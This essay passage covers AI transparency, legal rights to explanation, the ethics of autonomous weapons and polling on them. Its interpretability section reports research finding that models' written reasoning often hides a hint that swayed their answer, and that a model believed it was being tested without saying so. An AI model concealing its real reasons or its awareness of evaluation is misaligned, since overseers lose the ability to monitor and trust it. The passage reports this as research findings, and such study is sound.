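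In another experiment, memorising the words "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained their answer by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own actions often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories of what usually causes it.

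Choosing stockings isn't much like deciding a case. A stated reason can also be useful even if it isn't the real cause of the decision. Suppose a judge refuses bail and says it is because the defendant has missed court three times. The defendant can show that two of those absences were hospital stays, whatever the judge's real reason was. This is a good defence of giving reasons, but a machine that listed the facts behind its recommendation would let the defendant challenge them in the same way.

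Hill objects to the comparison in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, arguing that even if machines are no more opaque than people, they are opaque in a different way, and that this difference is what worries us. We have a lifetime's experience of human motives and weaknesses, so we know to look for tiredness in a doctor or prejudice in a judge. Few people would have thought to ask whether a machine was diagnosing pneumonia by recognising the hospital.

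Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that requires more transparency of algorithms than of people in two kinds of situation, and they apply their argument to automated transport. Two features of machines support this conclusion. A single system may decide thousands of cases, so understanding it once can prevent many mistakes, whereas understanding one driver's error reveals little about other drivers. Engineers can also rerun the same case with one detail changed to see what made the difference, which nobody can do with a judge because the judge will remember the first hearing.

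It can be right to expect more transparency from a machine than from a person, because the machine is easier to examine and there is more to gain. But a machine that falls short of that standard may still be easier to understand than the person it would replace. Choosing the person would then reduce both accuracy and transparency.

### How much anyone can learn about a current model

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had probably made the difference. In such cases, the models usually gave other reasons for their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written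 reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

More capable models haven't solved this problem. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

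Researchers can look inside the models instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

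Researchers have also made progress on understanding individual neurons, the small units inside a network that each combine many inputs into one number. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers were mostly wrong in their long-held view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts and are hopeless to study one by one. Treating a neuron's positive and negative values separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

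Two studies the following month supported parts of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

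A person could understand a model's neurons and still not understand its decision. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 for each token, which is a word or part of one. At one second per neuron, a person would take about 80 hours to read the neuron descriptions for a single token.

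These methods may well help experts find a shared flaw before a system goes into use. They don't yet provide an explanation that a patient can use, so current models remain opaque to the people whose cases they decide.

### A refused operation and an air strike

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to predict each patient's risk of dying in an operation, and refuses to operate if the risk is above 20%. London's argument supports trusting a well-tested prediction that nobody can explain, but it doesn't support the 20% limit, which is a judgment about what risks are worth taking. A refused patient can fairly ask someone to defend that judgment.

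The patient also needs to know which facts the system used, in case the record wrongly includes another patient's heart attack, and whether anything would reduce the risk. The hospital can provide all this without tracing the calculation, though it should check that its advice would make the operation safer and not just improve the score. A patient who gets these answers has little reason to prefer a surgeon's less accurate prediction. If the hospital can report only the refusal, wanting a surgeon to decide is more understandable, but asking the hospital for a proper explanation is still better than accepting 40 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, some of them fatal.

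With an air strike, reasons matter most before the attack, because the people it kills can't appeal afterwards. If a system reports that it has identified a rocket launcher from the tubes on a lorry's roof, an officer can check whether they are drainpipes. If it reports only that the target is 94% likely to be military, the officer has nothing specific to check. As with the hospital's AI, though, explanations are valuable here because they can improve accuracy. That is not a reason to prefer soldiers who can explain themselves if they still hit more of the wrong targets.

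Civilians also need to know how to stay safe. In principle, the laws of war protect them from deliberate attack as long as they take no direct part in the fighting. A system that responded to patterns in phone use or travel could kill someone for a habit they didn't know was dangerous, and an army couldn't publish the patterns without helping its enemies avoid them. Vredenburgh's argument concerns institutions within a society, but the complaint seems at least as serious when a foreign army decides whom to kill.

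Even so, choosing soldiers over a more accurate AI because the soldiers are more predictable would mean more wrongful attacks. The strongest argument for choosing them is that uncertainty about the AI affects everyone in the area, including the many people whom neither the soldiers nor the AI would attack but who can no longer tell which ordinary activities are safe.

### The legal right to an explanation

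The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the right to explanation* that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled whether people are entitled to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex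 formula would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

This ruling deals well with secrecy and lack of expertise. Complexity is harder to deal with, because a true answer about what would have changed the result may reveal little about how the system works. That answer would still help an applicant get a better score next time. Vredenburgh would rather tell people what generally helps borrowers repay, so that they improve their finances and not just their score.

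The EU's AI Act also lets people ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions that an organisation made using the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. It can apply even when a person made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. The right depends on rules for high-risk systems that were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

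The Act's right to an explanation would cover a public authority's use of AI to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but not a diagnostic system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it gives survivors of an air strike no such right.

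## Objections to machines deciding to kill

Suppose an army had an autonomous weapon that reported the reasons for every shot, and held a general responsible for whatever the weapon did. Many people would still object, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a human. But if the weapon killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, more civilians would die if the army used soldiers instead.

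### The case for autonomous weapons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has clearly identified the person in front of it. It doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can combine information from more sensors than a person could. People under stress tend to make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin thinks this tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and that robots need not have it.

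Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% admitted to damaging property unnecessarily or to hitting or kicking a noncombatant, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. If a comrade hurt or killed an innocent noncombatant, only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines agreed that they would report it. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people, and those who had lost a member of their team committed more violations.

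Armies also have a duty to their own troops. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) cites the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that commanders shouldn't expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. Strawser used it to defend remotely piloted drones in just wars, and it seems to support autonomous weapons too.

The survey shows that soldiers often behave badly, but it doesn't show that machines would do better. The whole case depends on machines being able to tell combatants from noncombatants, which Arkin lists among the "daunting problems" still to solve. Any weapon with nobody on board also has some of the same advantages. A drone pilot thousands of miles away can wait calmly too, unless an enemy jams the radio link.

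*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* takes Arkin's main point to be that a machine only has to outperform the average soldier. That is the right comparison for an army that would otherwise send average soldiers. If the army could instead use a well-trained crew operating by remote control, the machine should have to outperform that crew.

### Ten bystanders or six

Suppose, though, that the machine is better. Armed raiders are advancing on a village of 1,000 people, and the commander defending it can use either a human crew or an autonomous gun. Both would save the village and kill 30 raiders. On average, the crew would also kill ten bystanders from the village, and the gun would kill six. These estimates are reliable and allow for rare disasters.

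Choosing the crew can't be defended by saying that it is better to let four more villagers die than to use a forbidden weapon, because the commander's own soldiers will shoot those villagers. Many people think it is wrong to kill one person to save five, but that view doesn't support choosing the crew, since the commander's side does the killing in both cases.

An objection to autonomous weapons can be absolute, so that no number of lives saved would justify using them, or it can be one consideration to weigh against those lives. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for objections that would still count against autonomous weapons even if they achieved an army's legitimate aims with the fewest casualties. They leave open whether such an objection is enough to rule the weapons out.

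### Treating a person as data

The best-known objection of this kind is about dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called in 2013 for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and later argued that they reduce the people they target to ones and zeros. The philosopher Peter Asaro has argued that a person must consider each decision to take a life, because a process that nobody thinks through can't do justice to the person it kills. Their argument is roughly this:

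1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if whoever decides to do it can recognise them as a person and grasp what their death means.
2. A machine matches sensor readings to a description of a target, and can do neither.
3. So letting a machine decide violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets.

Partly for this reason, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow some autonomous weapons that target objects, under strict limits. In the village, the Committee could accept a machine that shot down the raiders' rockets, but not one that fired at the raiders.

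One reply is that ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has recognised as persons. An artillery crew that shells a map square may never know who was standing there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. A frightened soldier who shoots at a movement in the dark hasn't recognised anybody as a person either. A defender of the objection can answer that a human at least chose to shell the square, and that the soldier could have recognised the person. But it is hard to see how the victim benefits from an ability the soldier didn't use.

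Sparrow has also argued that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves because they fail to acknowledge the humanity of their targets. In *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow concedes that a weapon isn't evil in itself just because it can't tell soldiers from civilians, since even anti-personnel mines can be used to guard a marked site behind a fence. Skerker and colleagues find the argument unconvincing. They point out that poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit, but autonomous weapons needn't be, because a bullet hurts just as much whether a person or a machine aimed it.

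Skerker and colleagues try to save part of the objection by asking why soldiers may kill one another at all. They argue that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand the value of a life. A machine can't understand this, on their view, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die, so a commander can't give it permission to kill. They offer this mainly to explain why people find such weapons grotesque, and they don't expect it to convince sceptics. The argument also applies only to killing soldiers. Bystanders never gave anyone permission to shoot them, so a human who kills them has no permission either.

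If the objection is one to be weighed, we can calculate how much weight it needs. Let w be the extra harm of being killed by a machine instead of a person, as a fraction of the harm of being killed. The crew kills 40 people in total and the gun kills 36, so if the extra harm applies to everyone, the crew is the better choice when

40 < 36(1 + w),

which means that w must exceed one ninth. If it applies only to bystanders, w must exceed two thirds.

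| Bystanders killed by crew / by gun | Smallest w that favours the crew, if it applies only to bystanders | If it applies to raiders too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 9 | 11% | 3% |
| 10 / 6 | 67% | 11% |
| 10 / 1 | 900% | 29% |

When the gun would save only one bystander, someone who cares moderately about dignity can reasonably choose the crew. To choose the crew when the gun would save nine, they have to believe that being killed by a machine is almost a third worse than being killed by a person, even for raiders who chose to attack. Someone whose objection is absolute chooses the crew in every row, and would do so even if the gun killed no bystanders. That position is consistent, but in that last case it means accepting the deaths of ten villagers so that people, rather than a machine, kill the 30 attackers.

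### Acting for the right reasons

Strawser and the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins wanted an objection that better technology couldn't remove. In a 2015 paper, they made two connected arguments. Danaher sets out the first in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a complete list of rules.
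2. Nobody can do this.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgment.

The philosopher John McDowell's work supports the second premise. He argued that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong. Danaher doubts the first premise, because a machine could learn from a large set of examples without anybody writing down the principles. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because large language models can discuss moral problems their developers never thought of, without having been given a complete list of moral rules. It is still an open question whether this amounts to moral judgment or only resembles it.

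It may not matter much in practice. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. Their second argument is that it would still be missing something:

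1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, which a machine doesn't have.
3. So there is a moral reason not to let a machine decide, even if it always picks the right target.

To support the first premise, they describe a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a race he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most of us would still want the army to reject him, which suggests that we care about soldiers' motives as well as their conduct.

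But we also worry about what the racist will do when nobody is watching, and a machine has no hatred to act on. Purves and Jenkins later accepted, in their paper with Skerker, that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that such a machine is preferable to regular troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but might not. Only ideal troops would be better in this respect, and the lives that machines might save could still be a reason to use machines instead.

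Another reply is that the machine doesn't have to supply the reasons. *A case for “killer robots”* describes the philosopher Susanne Burri's suggestion that a conscientious officer should use autonomous weapons only where they can reliably identify people whom it is permissible to kill. In the village, the commander might let the gun fire only at trucks with mounted weapons on the north road. The commander gives this order for a good reason, to protect the villagers. Purves and colleagues could point out that the gun still chooses which truck to hit, but that choice looks less like a moral decision as the order becomes narrower.

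Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that their objection could be outweighed if machines made considerably fewer mistakes, and that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be an improvement on one that couldn't. Their argument can therefore justify choosing the crew if both options would kill ten bystanders, and perhaps if the gun would kill nine. It is hard to believe that it justifies four deaths, because nobody could comfortably tell the families that their relatives died so that the gunners would have the right thoughts.

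### Declining to fire

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. The soldier was a lawful target, but Orwell didn't shoot, because the man no longer looked like an enemy to him. The mercy objection is that people in danger have an interest in facing someone who might spare them when the rules allow killing, and a machine that feels no pity takes away that chance.

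Programmers can build in some restraint. They could forbid an autonomous gun to fire at children or at anyone running away, and since the gun has no life to lose, it could follow such rules when a human crew would be too frightened to. But nobody would have thought to write a rule for the case George Orwell described from the Spanish Civil War, when he decided not to shoot an enemy soldier partly because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran.

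The villager death counts already reflect the crew's mercy. If the gunners sometimes hold their fire out of pity, that is part of why they kill only ten villagers, and the gun still kills fewer. Mercy towards the raiders could change the comparison. Suppose the crew would kill 30 raiders and spare five others whom the gun would kill. The gun would then kill 35 raiders and six villagers, or 41 people in total, while the crew would kill 40. Anyone who counts all lives equally should then prefer the crew, but most people would give more weight to the villagers than to the men attacking them. The commander could also order the gun to stop firing as soon as the raiders turned back, which might save more of them than the crew's pity would.

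Soldiers who can choose to spare people can also choose to murder them. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, many of them under orders. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. Machines wouldn't have killed out of rage, but they wouldn't have intervened as Thompson did either. If an officer had ordered them to kill everyone, they would have done so unless someone had designed them not to.

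The best argument for mercy, which the village example leaves out, is that a government that wants to massacre its own citizens needs thousands of people to help, and some of them may refuse. With autonomous weapons, it might need only a few people. The argument is instrumental, but a low error rate doesn't answer it, because the government would intend these deaths. It applies more strongly to a police force or a dictator's army than to a gun guarding a village.

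### What the villagers would choose

Each villager has a 1% chance of dying if the crew defends the village and a 0.6% chance if the gun does. Almost anyone who mainly wanted to survive would choose the gun. A villager horrified at the thought of being killed by a machine could sincerely prefer the larger risk, but could hardly expect the neighbours to accept it too.

One possible answer is that the villagers have no right to give up their dignity. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-tossing because the spectacle violated human dignity, even though the man being thrown wanted to keep his job. But that ban only put a man out of work, whereas banning the gun would lead to four people's deaths. It is odd to protect someone's dignity by making them more likely to die against their will.

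The villagers also can't speak for the raiders, or for people in other wars. Skerker and colleagues mention the worry that leaders who can send machines will be more willing to fight. If the gun cuts bystander deaths from ten to six per battle, but such guns make battles more than two thirds more frequent, more bystanders will die in total (10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67). So a villager could consistently want the gun tonight and a treaty banning it everywhere. A ban would save lives overall only if it prevented enough fighting, or enough massacres, to make up for the lives that better aim would have saved, and nobody knows whether it would.

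### The rules in December 2026

There is no such treaty. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most countries wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others wanted to finish one within a year.

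UN talks on an autonomous weapons treaty collapsed in Geneva on November 21. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, says the conference settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

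Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and a ban without them would not cover two of the armies that matter most. Meanwhile, the ordinary laws of war apply whether or not a person picks the target.

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons says that they must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most new weapons of this kind before the military develops them and again before it uses them. A commander could satisfy the directive by deciding where and when to switch on the village's gun, much as Burri suggests.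 That would not meet the dignity objection, because no person would consider each death.

In 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about who should set such limits. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused in February, and in March Hegseth declared its products a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered their removal within 180 days.

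The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20.

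Anthropic and the Pentagon both base their stated arguments about weapons on practical results, not on dignity or mercy. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The court's majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an operation might fail because an overly constrained model shut down in the middle of it. If a later model reliably killed fewer bystanders than a human crew, Anthropic's stated objection would no longer apply, but Heyns's still would.

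## What the public thinks about autonomous weapons

Campaigners for a treaty often say that most people oppose autonomous weapons, and polls support this. But pollsters rarely mention accuracy, so their results can't show whether people would still object to a weapon that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Researchers have asked about this in experiments, and many people who seem opposed accept the weapon if it is safer.

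### What the polls asked

The market research company Ipsos has asked the same question in three international polls. It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. It explained that these differ from today's drones, for which people choose the targets, and then asked how respondents felt about the use of such weapons in war.

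| Poll | People asked | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| Late 2018 | 18,795 in 26 countries | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| Late 2020 | 20,505 in 28 countries | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* does not say who commissioned the 2017 poll. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban, commissioned the other two polls, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports 62% opposition in the last poll, one point higher than Ipsos' figure.

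Opposition rose between 2017 and 2018, but the two surveys covered different sets of countries. Individual countries moved in both directions: support in the United States fell from 34% to 24%, while opposition in Russia fell from 69% to 59%. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents in 2018, and 56% of Indians were in favour in 2020. Ipsos warns that its samples in India and several other countries are richer and more urban than those countries' populations.

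The campaign also commissioned a YouGov poll in ten European countries in October 2019. In that poll, 73% of respondents said their country should work towards an international ban, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019). In the autumn of 2024, Ipsos surveyed 20,025 adults in 27 countries for Lex International. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes the method but gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the war in Ukraine has changed people's minds.

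In the 2020 poll, Ipsos asked opponents to pick their concerns from a list. Of these opponents, 66% said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% that they would be unaccountable, 42% that they would suffer technical failures and 24% that they would be illegal. The answers in 2018 were almost the same. Since 61% of all respondents were opposed, about 40% of all respondents (0.61 × 0.66) chose the moral objection.

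If we take their answers literally, these people have a non-instrumental objection that no improvement in accuracy could remove. But it is easy to tick a box saying that machines should not be allowed to kill. Ipsos didn't ask what people would give up to keep machines from killing, or whether they thought soldiers would kill fewer civilians.

### How American answers change with the question

In American polls, support for AI-enabled weapons depends on what people assume other countries are doing. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation. In that poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing such weapons and 39% supported it, but support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries were developing them. *Adopting AI* (2023) cites an earlier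 survey that found a similar shift, from 30% to 45%.

People who change their answer in this way may still have a real moral objection. Someone can want a world in which nobody has these weapons and still not want their own country to be the only one without them. Many people hold this view of nuclear weapons. But their objection isn't absolute, because someone who thought that building such a weapon was always wrong would think so whatever China did.

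Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 2,200 American adults two questions about lethal force in March. Three quarters agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war "should involve meaningful human judgment", and 11% disagreed. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29% agreed and 57% disagreed. So at least 18% of the sample accepted that a weapon might sometimes decide alone but did not disagree that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment.

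Some of them were probably inconsistent. Others may have thought that a commander exercises human judgment by choosing when and where to switch the weapon on, which is roughly how the Pentagon's directive works. Almost anyone can support "meaningful human judgment" because the phrase doesn't specify what the human has to do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, published its poll during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Other pollsters asked about the dispute itself. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that, in a February survey for a technology think tank, half of Americans considered penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% considered it necessary for national security. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of registered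 voters sided with Anthropic. These results are poor evidence of opinion on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic was also refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans, and a person could support the company for that reason alone.

### Choosing between two drones

When a survey asks whether people support autonomous weapons, some say no because they oppose weapons in general, and others because they expect the machine to bomb the wrong house. The survey experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, avoids much of this confusion by making people choose between two drones that differ in who picks the target.

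In June 2022, the researchers asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot controls one remotely and decides which target to hit. A computer program controls the other and, once activated, decides without further human input. Both keep the UN's troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants said which drone the commander should use. They could answer "neither", but then had to say which of the two they preferred.

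The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. A control group learned nothing more about the risk to civilians. The other four read that data from previous operations showed one of the following:

- The two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents.
- They were equally likely to do so, and officers in the chain of command were responsible for minimising the risk and would be held accountable for any unlawful killing.
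- The piloted drone was somewhat more likely to do so.
- The piloted drone was much more likely to do so.

The researchers kept the stated risks fairly low, because people might have seen any strike with a high risk as indiscriminate. They relied partly on data suggesting that about one in eight people killed in American drone strikes was a civilian.

In the control group, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. The paper compares the groups using odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Stating that the risks were equal multiplied the odds by 2.011, which gives 0.151, or about 13%. Making the autonomous drone somewhat safer multiplied the odds by a further 10.24, and making it much safer multiplied them by another 1.241.

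| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone | Chose the piloted drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 93% |
| Equal for both | About 13% | About 87% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | About 61% | About 39% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | About 66% | About 34% |

The difference between 61% and 66% could easily be due to chance. The difference between 7% and 13% is also uncertain, since it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. The jump from 13% to 61% is far too large to be due to chance.

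### Most people want a pilot, but not at the cost of civilians

People prefer piloted drones by default partly because they believe autonomous ones make more mistakes. The researchers gave the control group's scenario to 300 other Americans, who estimated on average that the autonomous drone had a 55% chance of misidentifying its target and the piloted one 37%. Someone who believes this and chooses the pilot is trying to protect civilians, and may well be right about the weapons that exist today.

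But about 87% of people who read that the risks were equal still picked the pilot, when only about half would have if fear of mistakes were the only reason. Some may not have believed that the risks were equal. The more natural reading is that most people would rather have a human make the decision when nothing else is at stake, but will give this up to make civilians even slightly safer. In the example of the village and the autonomous gun, such a person gives slightly more weight to a death by machine, enough to decide between equal risks but not enough to justify killing more bystanders.

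That attitude is reasonable, and very different from the stubborn aversion in some of the forecasting experiments, where participants had seen the model do better and often bet against it anyway. Most of the people choosing a drone went with the better record as soon as they heard about it. But they had only read a number and hadn't watched the drone make a mistake. In the forecasting experiments, seeing the model make mistakes was what put people off it.

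About a third chose the pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer. They might be careless, distrustful or opposed in principle.

Carelessness can explain only part of this result. If some participants clicked at random, half of them would have chosen each drone. In the control group, 7% chose the autonomous drone, so at most 14% could have been clicking at random, which would account for at most seven of the 34 percentage points. Others may have skipped the risk figures and followed their instincts. The researchers asked everyone to recall the stated risk, and the jump in support remained in their checks, including one that left out people who recalled it incorrectly.

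Distrust would be a better excuse. A participant might think that data from previous operations are a poor guide to the next one, which is a sensible worry about a weapon whose enemies will try to fool it. Suppose that the piloted drone has a 5% risk of hitting civilians and the army says that the autonomous one has a 4% risk. (These numbers are invented, and weren't in the experiment.) A participant thinks that there is a 10% chance that the army's figure is worthless and that the true risk is 20%. The expected risk is then

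0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%,

so the participant should choose the pilot. If the army's figure were 1%, the expected risk would be 2.9%, and the participant should choose the machine.

People with doubts of this kind would therefore refuse a machine described as somewhat safer but accept one described as much safer. If there had been many of them, support would have been clearly higher in the group told that the machine was much safer, but it was barely higher. So most of the remaining third either didn't believe the figures at all or objected to the machine for a reason the figures didn't affect.

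The choice also left out a human in the loop, which many people would have liked. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 14% would rely on the human alone, while 81% wanted both.

### Reasons people give and information that moves them

When Ipsos offered opponents a list of concerns, more of them chose accountability than technical failure. The drone experiment suggests the opposite order. Naming accountable officers had no detectable effect on people's choices, even when the researchers repeated the comparison with a larger sample. When asked to explain their choice in their own words, only eight of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility.

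In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said that it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. But respondents who saw these problems were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Perhaps a sentence about accountable officers was too weak to reassure anyone, especially people who remember how rarely armies punish anyone for mistaken strikes. Or people may recognise accountability as a concern when someone suggests it but give it little weight when they choose.

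The evidence for the moral objection based on dignity is weak. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants said how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also judged whether an autonomous execution machine would be a more serious violation of prisoners' dignity. People with higher combined scores on these three questions were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. But agreeing that only humans should kill humans is nearly the same thing as preferring the pilot, and the link disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population.

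The researchers found no clear link between this score and people's choices in the two groups where the autonomous drone was safer. If dignity were an absolute barrier for many people, those who still refused the drone should have been the ones who cared most about dignity. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so the study could have missed a modest link. Still, it seems that many people who care about dignity will accept an undignified weapon if it spares civilians.

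Most people also don't think about the matter in terms of dignity. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the pilot's drone and being killed by the program's. However, 41% thought that being killed by the program was less ethical, and they were more likely to prefer the pilot. Some participants gave explicitly moral reasons. One wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands", and another that "humans have compassion, computers don't". Others combined morality with accuracy, such as the participant who expected a human to spare innocent people by choosing not to fire.

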